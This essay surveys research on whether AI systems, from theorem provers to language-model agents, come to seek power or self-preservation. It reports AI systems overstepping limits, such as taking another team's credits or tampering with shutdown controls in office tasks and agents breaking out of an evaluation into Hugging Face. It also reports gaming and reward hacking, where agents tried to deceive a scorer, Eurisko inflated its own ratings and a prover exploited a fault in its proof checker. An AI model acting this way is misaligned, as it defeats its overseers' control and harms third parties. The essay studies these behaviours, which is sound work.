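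Other evidence comes closer to first-party knowledge. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without being asked, reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned suspecting a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably, but that research on its causes and on whether developers can prevent it is still early.

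A model's description of itself can also depend heavily on the kind of text it is asked for. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes a model that gave incompatible accounts of what it was when the framing changed. At one stage of training, researchers asked it for 25 diary entries as a fictional AI and 25 as itself. It used ideas or terms from AI in 12 of the fictional entries but in only one of its own. A simple explanation is that it had learned from human diaries. It could likewise have learned the standard disclaimer that begins "As an AI language model" from transcripts of AI assistants, so the disclaimer alone is weak evidence that a model has located itself.

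All of these models were trained on text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that a filter for such text flagged 9.3% of the data in a large collection of web pages. The filter was broad enough to catch text about hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Developers also train their models on conversations in which an assistant describes itself as an AI. A model with this background has something like Lingens's biography, and many hints that the biography is its own. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether a system without such text could locate itself.

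Models trained only on old text would be a better test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1930. That text doesn't describe language models, though it may mention robots, which first appeared on stage in 1921. Most of the text comes from scanned pages, so repeated scanning errors might be a clue that a machine had copied the books. Researchers could ask Talkie what it is and whether anything about its text seems odd.

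Researchers could not question a mathematics-only system in words, because it would have no human language and no word for itself. They would have to look inside the network instead. Li and colleagues cite work in which researchers used simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activity of the open-weight model Llama 3.3, whether it was processing a test. Researchers could similarly train one prover on problems from two hidden sources and check whether its internal activity distinguishes them. If it did, the prover would have learned that its problems differ in origin, which is still far from knowing that anyone sent them.

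## Knowing that power is useful and being disposed to seek it

Even if a prover somehow learned where its problems come from and that someone could turn it off, whether it would try to stay on would depend on its dispositions. Knowledge and disposition can each exist without the other. A doctor can know exactly what smoking does to the lungs and still smoke, while a baby pulls its hand away from a hot stove without understanding burns.

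### From belief to action

Hume held that a belief moves someone to act only if they also have a relevant desire. Believing that there is water in the next room, for example, won't make someone go there for a drink unless they want one. If Hume was right, believing a theorem about power can lead a system to seek power only if it already wants something that power would help it get. Some philosophers make an exception for moral beliefs, and think that recognizing that one ought to keep a promise can be enough to make one keep it. This exception wouldn't cover the theorem, which describes what most reward functions favour and doesn't address what anyone ought to do.

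Immanuel Kant held that a rational agent who wills an end also wills the means it knows are necessary. This principle is compatible with Hume's view but makes it much less reassuring, because almost any desire might then be enough to make an agent seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes Bostrom's version, on which even agents that place no value on survival for its own sake would usually "care instrumentally to some degree about their own survival". In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) explains in the same way why some present-day AI agents resist deactivation. On this account, they resist because they have a task, some tools and some awareness of their situation, not because they have a survival instinct.

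But the means-end principle leads to self-preservation only for certain goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats Bostrom's claim that an agent that only calculates digits of pi would have reason to acquire unlimited resources. This is plausible if the goal is for as many digits as possible to exist, since another day of running or another computer would add digits. Suppose instead that the goal is for every digit the agent gives to be correct. After ten correct digits the agent has met this goal completely, and turning it off would not change that. If anything, continuing would add a risk of error. Only the goal about how many digits exist depends on enough of the world for being turned off or gaining computers to matter.

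Turner argues that a reward used in training need not become the network's goal, so a prover rewarded for valid proofs might acquire either sort of goal, or neither.

The agent must also plan. In the earlier model with a corridor, an agent that always takes the action with the highest reward on the next step will stop, because the corridor gives no reward. Even if the agent could prove that continuing is worth more in the long run, the proof would affect its behavior only if its choices depended on such calculations. A network can also produce whatever its training reinforced in similar situations, without comparing futures.

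### Working out the right choice and making another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model follows a decision rule that it can state and calculate. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma2 a set of buttons and 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could. Each button gave random rewards around its own unknown average. Pressing the button with the best record earns a good reward now, but pressing an unfamiliar one gives information that can improve every later choice.

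A well-known rule, the upper confidence bound, balances these considerations. It adds a bonus to each button's average so far and picks the button with the highest total. A button's bonus shrinks as the player presses it more often. Suppose green has averaged 0.5 over many presses and has a bonus of 0.2, while blue has averaged 0.4 over two presses and has a bonus of 0.6. The rule picks blue because its total is 1.0 and green's is 0.7.

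Schmied and colleagues asked the model to write out the rule, calculate the totals, and then choose. Its calculation gave the right button in 87% of cases, but when it did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction puts this figure at 64%). In a related experiment, the model had to try every button at the start, and it then came close to the rule's results. The model was therefore worse at seeking information, which can improve later choices, than at using information it already had.

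Knowing the right action had not been enough to make Gemma2 take it, but training changed how smaller versions behaved. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn reward, led one of them to try more of the buttons. An extra reward of 1 for pressing an untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Another copy learned to match the rule by imitating games played using that rule. These experiments don't show that training would have closed the gap between knowledge and action in the larger model. Gemma2 is also far behind the models of late 2026, which may act on their own reasoning more reliably, but it still usually took a different action a few words after deriving the right one.

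Questions about decision theory also separate knowledge from attitude, though only in words. In Newcomb's problem, you can take just a closed box, or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so almost always get the million.

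The research organisation Epoch AI describes DTBench, a benchmark of 537 questions about problems of this type, most written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test how well a model reasons about the theories. The other 130 ask about its attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. A model could answer all 407 correctly and still favour either theory.

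Models that score higher on the 407 questions more often favour evidential decision theory, and it is unclear why. The correlation can't show that understanding produced the attitude, since better models also differ in their training. Reinforcement learning in a game with other agents has moved one model, Kimi K2.6, towards causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion. These attitudes are also only answers to questions, and a model that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem might still take both if it faced the choice.

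### Facts that models met only in documents

Learning a fact from training text, with no example of anyone acting on it, is a closer parallel to learning a theorem. In 2023, *Taken out of context* reported an early test of this with seven fictional chatbots. The researchers trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on descriptions of the chatbots, for instance that one called Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the model questions in English and named a chatbot in each prompt, so the model didn't have to infer which one to be.

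When the training data repeated a single sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the model performed the right task at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before this training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, the score rose to 17%. Recalling the descriptions was easier than acting on them, and even the smallest models in the study learned to recall them well.

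A further experiment combined such facts with reward. The researchers trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews in the role of Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 more for being in German, a bonus the prompt never mentioned. After 500 training steps, the model trained on documents about Pangolin wrote 88% of its reviews in German. A control model trained on documents that didn't mention Pangolin never learned to earn the bonus.

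The model got the idea of answering in German from the description, and the reward made it a habit. Afterwards, it tended to answer in German even when given the names of other chatbots. A prover might similarly get the idea for a behaviour from a theorem and then happen to be rewarded for it in training, but it would first have to identify which of its outputs counted as that behaviour.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported preliminary work at Anthropic on a more worrying behaviour, reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers trained some models on invented documents saying that Claude often does this, and others on documents saying that it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it.

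In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while those about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. In a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2% and the second lowered it to 2.9%. In one of the other models, the documents about a cheating Claude did not raise the rate.

The documents about an honest Claude also led the largest model to reason about maximising reward more often, in 2.2% of its responses, up from 0.5%, even though it cheated less. Hu and colleagues suggest that the increase happened because some of the documents presented following the user's wishes as the best way to earn reward.

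Training on documents changed the models' behaviour in this experiment. But the documents described how an AI called Claude behaves, and the models may have learned to play that character more than they learned a reason to act that way. A theorem about reward functions doesn't describe a character to imitate. The experiment also used at least 92 million tokens (word fragments) of invented text for each set of documents, and more realistic training afterwards removed most of the worst effects. For example, attempts to overwrite the tests that graded a program fell to roughly zero.

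Tice and colleagues studied how text about AI influences language models when it is included from the beginning of training. They built four models with 6.9 billion parameters each that differed only in their training text about AI. Each test question offered two actions, one of which would serve many possible bad goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Some questions came from articles and others from textbooks. Some of the training documents were invented, and these covered situations like those in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

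| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had no strong tendency to seek power. The model in the last row was trained on documents about well-behaved AI, many of which described a system that considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Its training data therefore included a great deal about how such actions could help an AI, yet it chose them least often. Removing the subject from the training data had a much smaller effect.

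Some of this influence survived further training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary one, so the effects of early training don't simply carry through to the finished system. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions instead of acting, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs to measure chance variation.

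### What prompts and assigned tasks contribute

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 scenarios on topics such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judges whether each response shows instrumental behaviour. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short instruction to the end of every scenario and measured the effect on several versions of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models.

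One prompt ending told the model to prioritize finishing the task without interruption and encouraged it to keep control of the resources it needed. With this ending, the 30-billion-parameter Instruct version gave instrumental responses in 81.69% of cases. With an ending that forbade deception and resistance to shutdown, the rate was 2.82%. The model had the same knowledge in both conditions, so the difference came from the instruction. Part of the drop came from refusals, which rose from about 13% to 20%.

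The base version of the same model, which had no training in following instructions, fell only from 60% to about 25%. Sensitivity to the prompt therefore also comes partly from training. The test is small and an AI model judged the responses, but neither limitation is likely to explain a gap of 79 points. The responses may not show how the model would act, however, since describing how one would evade shutdown in a story is different from doing it.

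The way a prompt frames a situation can matter as much as its instructions. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulation where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. The other four models tested never attacked. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean about five attacks without the game framing and one with it.

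*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises two well-known studies of self-preservation for putting models into artificial crises and giving them explicit goals. In one, which covered 16 major models, the harmful action was the only option that preserved the goal, so models may have treated the scenario as a puzzle with one solution. The review concludes that such evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler responses to the scenario's design.

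Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid these problems in *Instrumental Choices* by giving agents ordinary office work. The agents had a computer and a set of tools, and each of the seven kinds of task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent must keep a cloud service running when its team's budget falls short. It can ask for more money, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent must submit an analysis before its machine shuts down, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls to gain time.

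Ten models went through eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The versions differed in one respect at a time, which allowed Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues to compare possible causes:

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
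| Make the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Describe success as critical | 0.0 |
| Add existential stakes to a critical task | −0.5 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless for the task | −7.6 |

These results fit the means-end principle fairly well. The agents took the shortcut more often when they couldn't finish without it and less often when it didn't help, while dramatic language made almost no difference. In 83 of the 86 cases, the agent's visible actions and words suggested that it was trying to complete its task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official procedure first. However, the user supplied the goal, and the agents pursued shutdown controls or extra credits only as far as the task called for them.

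The means-end principle doesn't explain why the models behaved differently. When the official procedure for the budget task was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in any version, while two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. All of these models are capable enough to find the shortcut, so the most likely explanation is that their training gave them different dispositions towards rules.

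The study measured behaviour, not motives, and some of the shortcuts, such as borrowing a more privileged account, are only loosely related to survival or power. Blocking the official procedure also made the task depend on whether the agent had the skill to get round the block. Eleven transcripts contained clear signs that the agent suspected a test, and it may have suspected one in others without saying so.

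### Rewards for correct answers

Training on mathematics could itself create a disposition to seek power if rewards for solutions taught a system to value whatever lets it keep solving problems. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. In the last phase of training, the model earned rewards when an automatic check, such as testing a program or comparing an answer with a known one, found its output correct.

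They gave the 76 scenarios of InstrumentalEval to 16 of these copies. The rate of instrumental responses was 25.0% after the model learned from example answers and 38.2% after it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The rate reached 46.1% early in the phase with automatic checks, then fell to 11.8% in the finished model. Compared with the copy that scored 25.0%, the finished model stopped giving instrumental responses in 13 scenarios and started giving them in three. A 32-billion-parameter version also scored lower after the phase with automatic checks than before it.

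The peak is uncertain because two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the responses at that stage, barely better than chance, compared with 88% for the finished model. The 1,024-token limit on responses may also have affected the result. If the later copies reasoned for longer, the limit could have cut off their answers and left the judge less to object to.

With those reservations, rewarding correct answers did not steadily strengthen instrumental behaviour in this model, and may have weakened it. Training changed how often the model gave instrumental responses, but presumably left its knowledge of shutdown largely unchanged.

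### The agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills went outside the evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated the attack, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part.

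Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers and looked for a way to deceive it. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Getting into another company's systems was thus an instrumental subgoal, a means to a passing score.

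The assigned task, together with training that had made the agents very persistent at scored tasks, could explain that goal even if none of them had reasoned from a general principle that power is useful. Recognising that the attack was outside their assigned work also didn't stop agents from joining it. But wanting a high score for themselves can't be the whole explanation, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

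METR's evidence about motives came largely from the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators had to use AI agents to read most of this material, and they say these AI readers were often unreliable. The records also missed a small part of the activity.

### A system with nobody to imitate

All the language models in these experiments learned from human text, which is full of people who protect themselves, compete for resources and work around obstacles. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that self-preservation in AI experiments most likely reflects this text rather than a drive the model derived from first principles. Chin's explanation, which relies on goals, tools and awareness, doesn't require imitation. Tice and colleagues' results fit the imitation explanation, while the effect of usefulness in the office tasks fits Chin's. Both explanations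 could be right, because a model could learn from people the general habit of using whatever means a task requires.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need a system that had proved the theorem about most goals itself and had no human behaviour to copy. They could train two copies of a prover on the same formal mathematics, but include the theorem and its proof in only one copy's training. Both copies would then face choices in which some options keep more problems available for later, with no reward for choosing those options. If the copy with the theorem chose them more often, knowledge alone would have changed its behaviour. If the two copies behaved alike, that copy would have learned the theorem without applying it to its own choices.

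## Subgoals and resource use inside theorem provers

Every proof search involves choices a little like those in the proposed experiment. A prover has to find intermediate statements that are worth proving only because of what they lead to, and divide limited computation among them. In Bostrom's terms, it has instrumental subgoals and resources, even if it has no information about anything outside mathematics.

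### A proof and its subgoals

One example is the theorem that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first few are 3, 7, 11 and 19. Showing that no finite list of such primes is complete is enough to prove the theorem, so a prover can start with any finite list and look for a way to produce another such prime.

One approach is to construct a number N that must have a prime factor of the right kind but can't have one that is on the list. Let N be 4 times the product of the listed primes, minus 1. The prover now has two subgoals:

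- No prime on the list divides N. This holds because each of them divides N + 1.
- Some prime factor of N leaves a remainder of 3. Since N is odd, each of its prime factors leaves a remainder of 1 or 3. If they all left 1, then N would too, but N leaves 3.

The second subgoal needs a lemma of its own, that the product of two numbers with remainder 1 also has remainder 1. Multiplying out proves it:

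(4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1.

If the list is 3, 7 and 11, then N is 923, which equals 13 × 71, and 71 is a prime of the right kind that wasn't on the list.

The lemma about remainders matters here only because it helps prove the theorem. The proof also uses the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, as do the proofs of many other theorems. That fact is therefore likely to be useful for the next theorem in number theory that a prover is given, even when that theorem isn't known in advance. This is an example of Goal Realization within mathematics, with theorems as the goals.

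### Spending a limited budget

Suppose a prover has two approaches to a theorem. Approach A works with probability 0.5 and takes 10 units of computation. Approach B works with probability 0.3 and takes 3 units. If the prover starts with A and turns to B only if A fails, it uses 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 11.5 units on average. If it starts with B, it uses 3 + 0.7 × 10 = 10. It should try B first, even though B is less likely to work, because B has a higher chance of success per unit of computation.

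The order changes when an approach works only if the prover can prove all of several lemmas. Suppose two lemmas each take 5 units to try, and the prover has a 90% chance of proving one and a 20% chance of proving the other. Starting with the easier lemma takes 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 units on average. Starting with the harder one takes 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6, because the prover usually fails to prove it and can then drop the approach without trying the easier one.

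A prover must also decide which lemmas to store. Suppose ten steps are possible at every point and the shortest proof has six steps. The prover then has 10⁶, or a million, sequences of that length to search. A stored lemma adds an eleventh possible step at every point. If the lemma doesn't help, the number of sequences rises to 11⁶, or about 1.77 million. If it replaces three of the six steps with one, the proof needs only four steps, and the number falls to 11⁴, or 14,641. So storing lemmas that shorten many proofs reduces the total search, but storing any others adds to it.

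Keeping several approaches open has option value. Suppose two approaches each work with probability 1/2, independently. Carrying one out takes 10 units, but a 1-unit test shows whether it will work. With 11 units, the prover can test one approach, carry it out if it passes, and otherwise switch to the other. This succeeds with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 if the prover had deleted the second approach to save memory.

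With a budget of 10 units, the chance is also only 1/2, because the prover doesn't have enough to run the test. The eleventh unit would be just as useful if the theorem were about triangles. Computation is therefore a convergent resource even for a system whose goals are all mathematical. Whether the system can get more of it is a separate question.

### How provers make these choices

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, treats proving as a decision process. The state is what remains to be proved in Lean, and an action is a line of proof. Each line gives a reward of −1, so a 12-line proof scores −12 and a 20-line proof scores −20. When a line splits the goal into independent subgoals, AlphaProof scores the split by the subgoal that needs the longest proof. A neural network suggests lines and estimates how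 many more the proof will need, and a search procedure uses these estimates to choose which branch to extend.

In this process the finished proof is a terminal state, and AlphaProof does best by reaching it as soon as possible. This doesn't contradict the theorems about most reward functions, because AlphaProof's designers wanted short proofs and so chose a reward function that favours ending.

For its hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the target and trains on them before returning to the original. One variant of the theorem above concerns primes that leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 6, and the same proof works if 6 replaces 4 in the formula for N. AlphaProof spent up to three days on a single Olympiad problem. Training on variants resembles cognitive enhancement on Bostrom's list, since the system becomes a better prover in order to reach a particular goal.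 But people wrote this procedure into the program, so the network didn't have to identify it as useful.

In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a large language model writes a proof outline in Lean that states the subgoals but leaves their proofs blank, and a smaller model tries to fill them in. ByteDance's Seed-Prover saves the lemmas it proves so that later attempts at the same problem can use them.

By 2026, general-purpose models were making more of these decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis published in August, three months before the successful one. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again,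 it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, called subagents. Two developed the main ideas, with contributions from 13 others, while 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Another 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper.

The hypothesis states that all zeros of a certain function, except some well-understood ones, lie on one line. Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the remaining zeros do, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but it did not prove the hypothesis itself. It had assigned half of its subagents to ideas that failed, which is reasonable when nobody can tell in advance which approach will work.

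The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output. OpenAI's successful work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September took around 130 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, or about 4,000 times as many. In both cases a company decided how much computation to allot to the problem, and the model chose how to use it.

### Whether a prover's goals would extend outside mathematics

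In a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that "human math is very much about goals", because people want to prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He thought that people prove theorems partly by reusing abilities that evolved for making stone tools and dealing with each other. If so, skill at proofs might carry over to tools and people more readily than it seems. Ngo's intuition was that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without any goals about the world.

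Yudkowsky didn't rule this out. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* collects his remarks on a different kind of mathematician, a "shallow mind" that would learn a vast number of simple patterns by setting itself problems. An outer search procedure, like that of the game-playing program AlphaZero, would direct it. That procedure might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, so he thought a superhuman prover that wasn't an agent would plausibly be much easier to build. He wasn't sure it would work. Among systems trained only on mathematics, he was less worried about one at the level of a "village idiot" than one at Einstein's level.

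General-purpose language models produced the major proofs of 2026, so those proofs don't test Yudkowsky's proposal. AlphaProof is closer to it in design, but works on a much smaller scale than he had in mind.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has written on agent foundations, distinguishes between human mathematicians planning their thoughts, by considering which ideas are likely to be fruitful, and planning material actions, such as writing something down or talking to a colleague. She argues that a system proving hard enough theorems will do better if it plans its thoughts, whether or not it also plans material actions. The budget decisions above are all examples of planning thoughts, and none of them requires a prover to represent the fact that it runs on a computer.

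Taylor also suggests how one kind of planning might lead to the other. Developers often regularise a network, which means pushing its training towards simpler solutions. A planner that pursues some general target might be simpler than one that aims only to produce the proofs it is asked for. Taylor speculates that a regularised AI mathematician might therefore pursue something abstract, such as empowerment or a sense of beauty learned from mathematics. If it had also learned about the real world, it might pursue the same target there.

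For example, a prover could learn to prefer positions from which it can reach many different statements, much as Othello players learned to prefer positions with many moves. This would be a good rule of thumb within a proof. If the prover also had a model of the server it runs on, and applied the rule to that model, the rule would favour staying switched on. Taylor calls this part of the argument speculative, and grants that such a system would probably solve its problems less well than one that cared only about solving them. She also thinks the danger may be smaller for neural networks, because training adjusts them directly for performance on their problems.

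Others go further in online discussions of the same question. They argue that a network trained only to win at chess won't model anything outside the game, however large the network is. Such modeling uses capacity that could be used for chess, so training removes it long before the network could use it to interfere with training. The same should hold for a network trained only to prove theorems, unless the mathematics concerns the real world or the system itself.

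Their opponents answer that chess programs ignore the world only because they aren't intelligent enough to think about it. They argue that people who discovered they were living in a simulation would soon care whether someone might turn it off, even though nothing in their evolution had concerned life outside it. But those people would already want to go on living, so the comparison assumes the desire whose origin is in question.

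The selection argument is convincing for anything that uses capacity without affecting the score, but much weaker for things outside mathematics that do affect it. Suppose a scheduling program gives extra time to searches with a high predicted chance of success, and training rewards the prover for each proof it completes. A network whose predictions are too high will get more time, complete more proofs and receive more reward. Training would then strengthen a habit of gaining computation, even if the network had no representation of a scheduler or a computer. Even training "on proofs alone" involves more than proofs, because a program has to run the search, check the result and record the score.

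### Programs that exploited their own scoring

Douglas Lenat followed AM with a program called Eurisko, which could also write new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for guiding its own search. It rated the worth of each heuristic with a number, based partly on the discoveries the heuristic had contributed to. In 1983 Lenat described a new heuristic whose rating had quickly risen almost to the maximum. He couldn't see why at first, but then found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers.

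A higher worth gave a heuristic more influence over what Eurisko did next, so this heuristic gained a larger share of the program's effort along with credit it hadn't earned. It was a few lines of code with no model of itself or of Lenat, and it spread because the scoring rewarded it. Eurisko's heuristics could edit the rest of the program, including any safeguard Lenat added, so he eventually put a small part of the code where they couldn't change it.

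Eurisko also produced the opposite of self-preservation. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he sometimes arrived in the morning to find the program effectively dead. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night. Rewarding whatever scores well can lead to self-preservation or its opposite, depending on how the scores are assigned.

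Modern provers have found faults in proof checkers. In 2025, the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to solve some university competition problems that the much larger version couldn't. Some of these solutions depended on a fault in the version of Lean that DeepSeek was using, which could let an unfinished proof pass as complete. Training had rewarded the network for proofs that passed Lean's check.

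The prover gained a "proved" verdict and the reward that came with it, but no extra computing time, access to other machines or protection from shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to get a passing score, but they had tools and extensive knowledge of computers. In DeepSeek's case, there is no sign that the network recognized that it was exploiting a fault. To the network, a line that works because of a fault is no different from any other line that works.

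People can make this kind of exploit very difficult when a proof matters. When the Lean and Mathlib communities examined the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two of the checkers they used had been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. A prover might also prove an easier statement that resembles the right one, so the communities put the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports a separate check in which a second, independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on.

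These precautions protect anyone who uses the finished proof, but they don't limit what a system does while it searches for one, which is where Minsky saw the danger.

### Minsky's machine and the proof of November 2026

The machine in Minsky's story turns the planet into computing resources in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof that Alpöge and Claude found reached the same goal under very different conditions:

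| | Minsky's machine | The proof of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | The people who built it | Alpöge |
| Who chose the method | The machine | Alpöge at first, and increasingly Claude |
| Who supplied the computing | The machine, from the matter around it | Presumably Anthropic |
| What the machine controlled | Physical resources as well as the search | Mathematical ideas and Lean code |

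People set the goal in both cases. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Williams cites for the solar-system version, someone also asks an AI agent to prove the hypothesis. The cases differ in who controlled the means of pursuing that goal.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration, whose timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI published a relevant idea, to November 16. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered the search towards a similar setting for the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude then came up with much of what was new. The argument applies a construction many times in a row, and Claude proposed a chain of √X links to study the primes up to a number X, or 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Claude therefore did much more than fill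 in details, but its choices were about mathematics.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computation this took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a personal blog post, points out that Alpöge works for a company with enormous resources and hasn't disclosed how much of them he used. Whatever the amount, it was small enough for one company to provide within six weeks alongside its other work.

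The Lean code is an extreme example of a proof divided into subgoals. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code's 175,187 files, shows that two of them contain the whole claim. One defines the statements, and the other proves them by citing theorems from the rest. Every file except the one with the final proofs is imported by at least one other, so nearly all of the 17 million lines are, at least formally, a means to something else.

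Most of those means were unnecessary. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later wrote that he had let the proof grow partly because he finds big numbers funny. A version posted on November 25, which Rubinstein also checked, has only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The case faintly resembles Minsky's machine, since a goal of having a proof gives no weight to how much the proof uses up. But here people had made the extra storage and computing time available, and a person had decided not to economise.

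The proof refutes one simple reading of the story, that any machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have to seize the planet's resources first. It is much weaker evidence of how often a capable system would try to seize resources if it could. If the system tried to take unauthorized computing power in one such project out of a hundred, a single project would still go well 99% of the time, so one success hardly distinguishes that rate from zero. And if the system had no way to take more computing power, a success would be likely whatever it was disposed to do.

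Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who responded to the proof by describing a different danger from Minsky's. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can reliably test, including improving AI. That could happen even if no prover ever forms a goal outside mathematics, because people would apply the methods to other work.

The failed attempt in August bears more directly on Minsky's story, because the goal remained out of reach and more computation might have helped. By Anthropic's account, Claude was sceptical that it could make progress, and Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude had shell access, and its subagents ran 2,400 commands for purposes such as numerical checks. When it had a partial result, it offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. This is some evidence that a system can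 work hard on an unsolved problem without trying to gain computation by any means available. But unlike a mathematics-only system, Claude learned from human text and from training meant to make it a helpful assistant.

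## Asking a mathematical oracle about agents and self-reference

A mathematical oracle would answer formally stated questions with proofs and do nothing else, so it would have much less freedom than Claude had in August. Some AI safety writers hope such a system could solve mathematical problems about safe agents without any information about the world.

Yudkowsky considered this possibility in his debate with Ngo. He uses "pivotal act" to mean an action drastic enough to end the period in which AI could destroy humanity. He said that if an AI could perform one just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to anyone, this would "trump everything else as the obvious line of research". *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* also quotes his caveat that he wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody.

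To illustrate, he imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers with a + b = c. Proving the conjecture would then be a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world. A prover that strong is no longer far-fetched, since Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and the Lean community's checks confirmed the proof. But there are still no such aliens, nor anything else that would make one proof so valuable.

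### What people would ask

An "Oracle AI" is a system that only answers questions, so it can affect the world only through whoever asks them. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, point out that a superintelligent oracle might still do harm by manipulating its user. They list precautions others have proposed, such as isolating the machine, allowing it to answer only yes or no, and resetting it after every question so that it can't carry out a plan over many answers.

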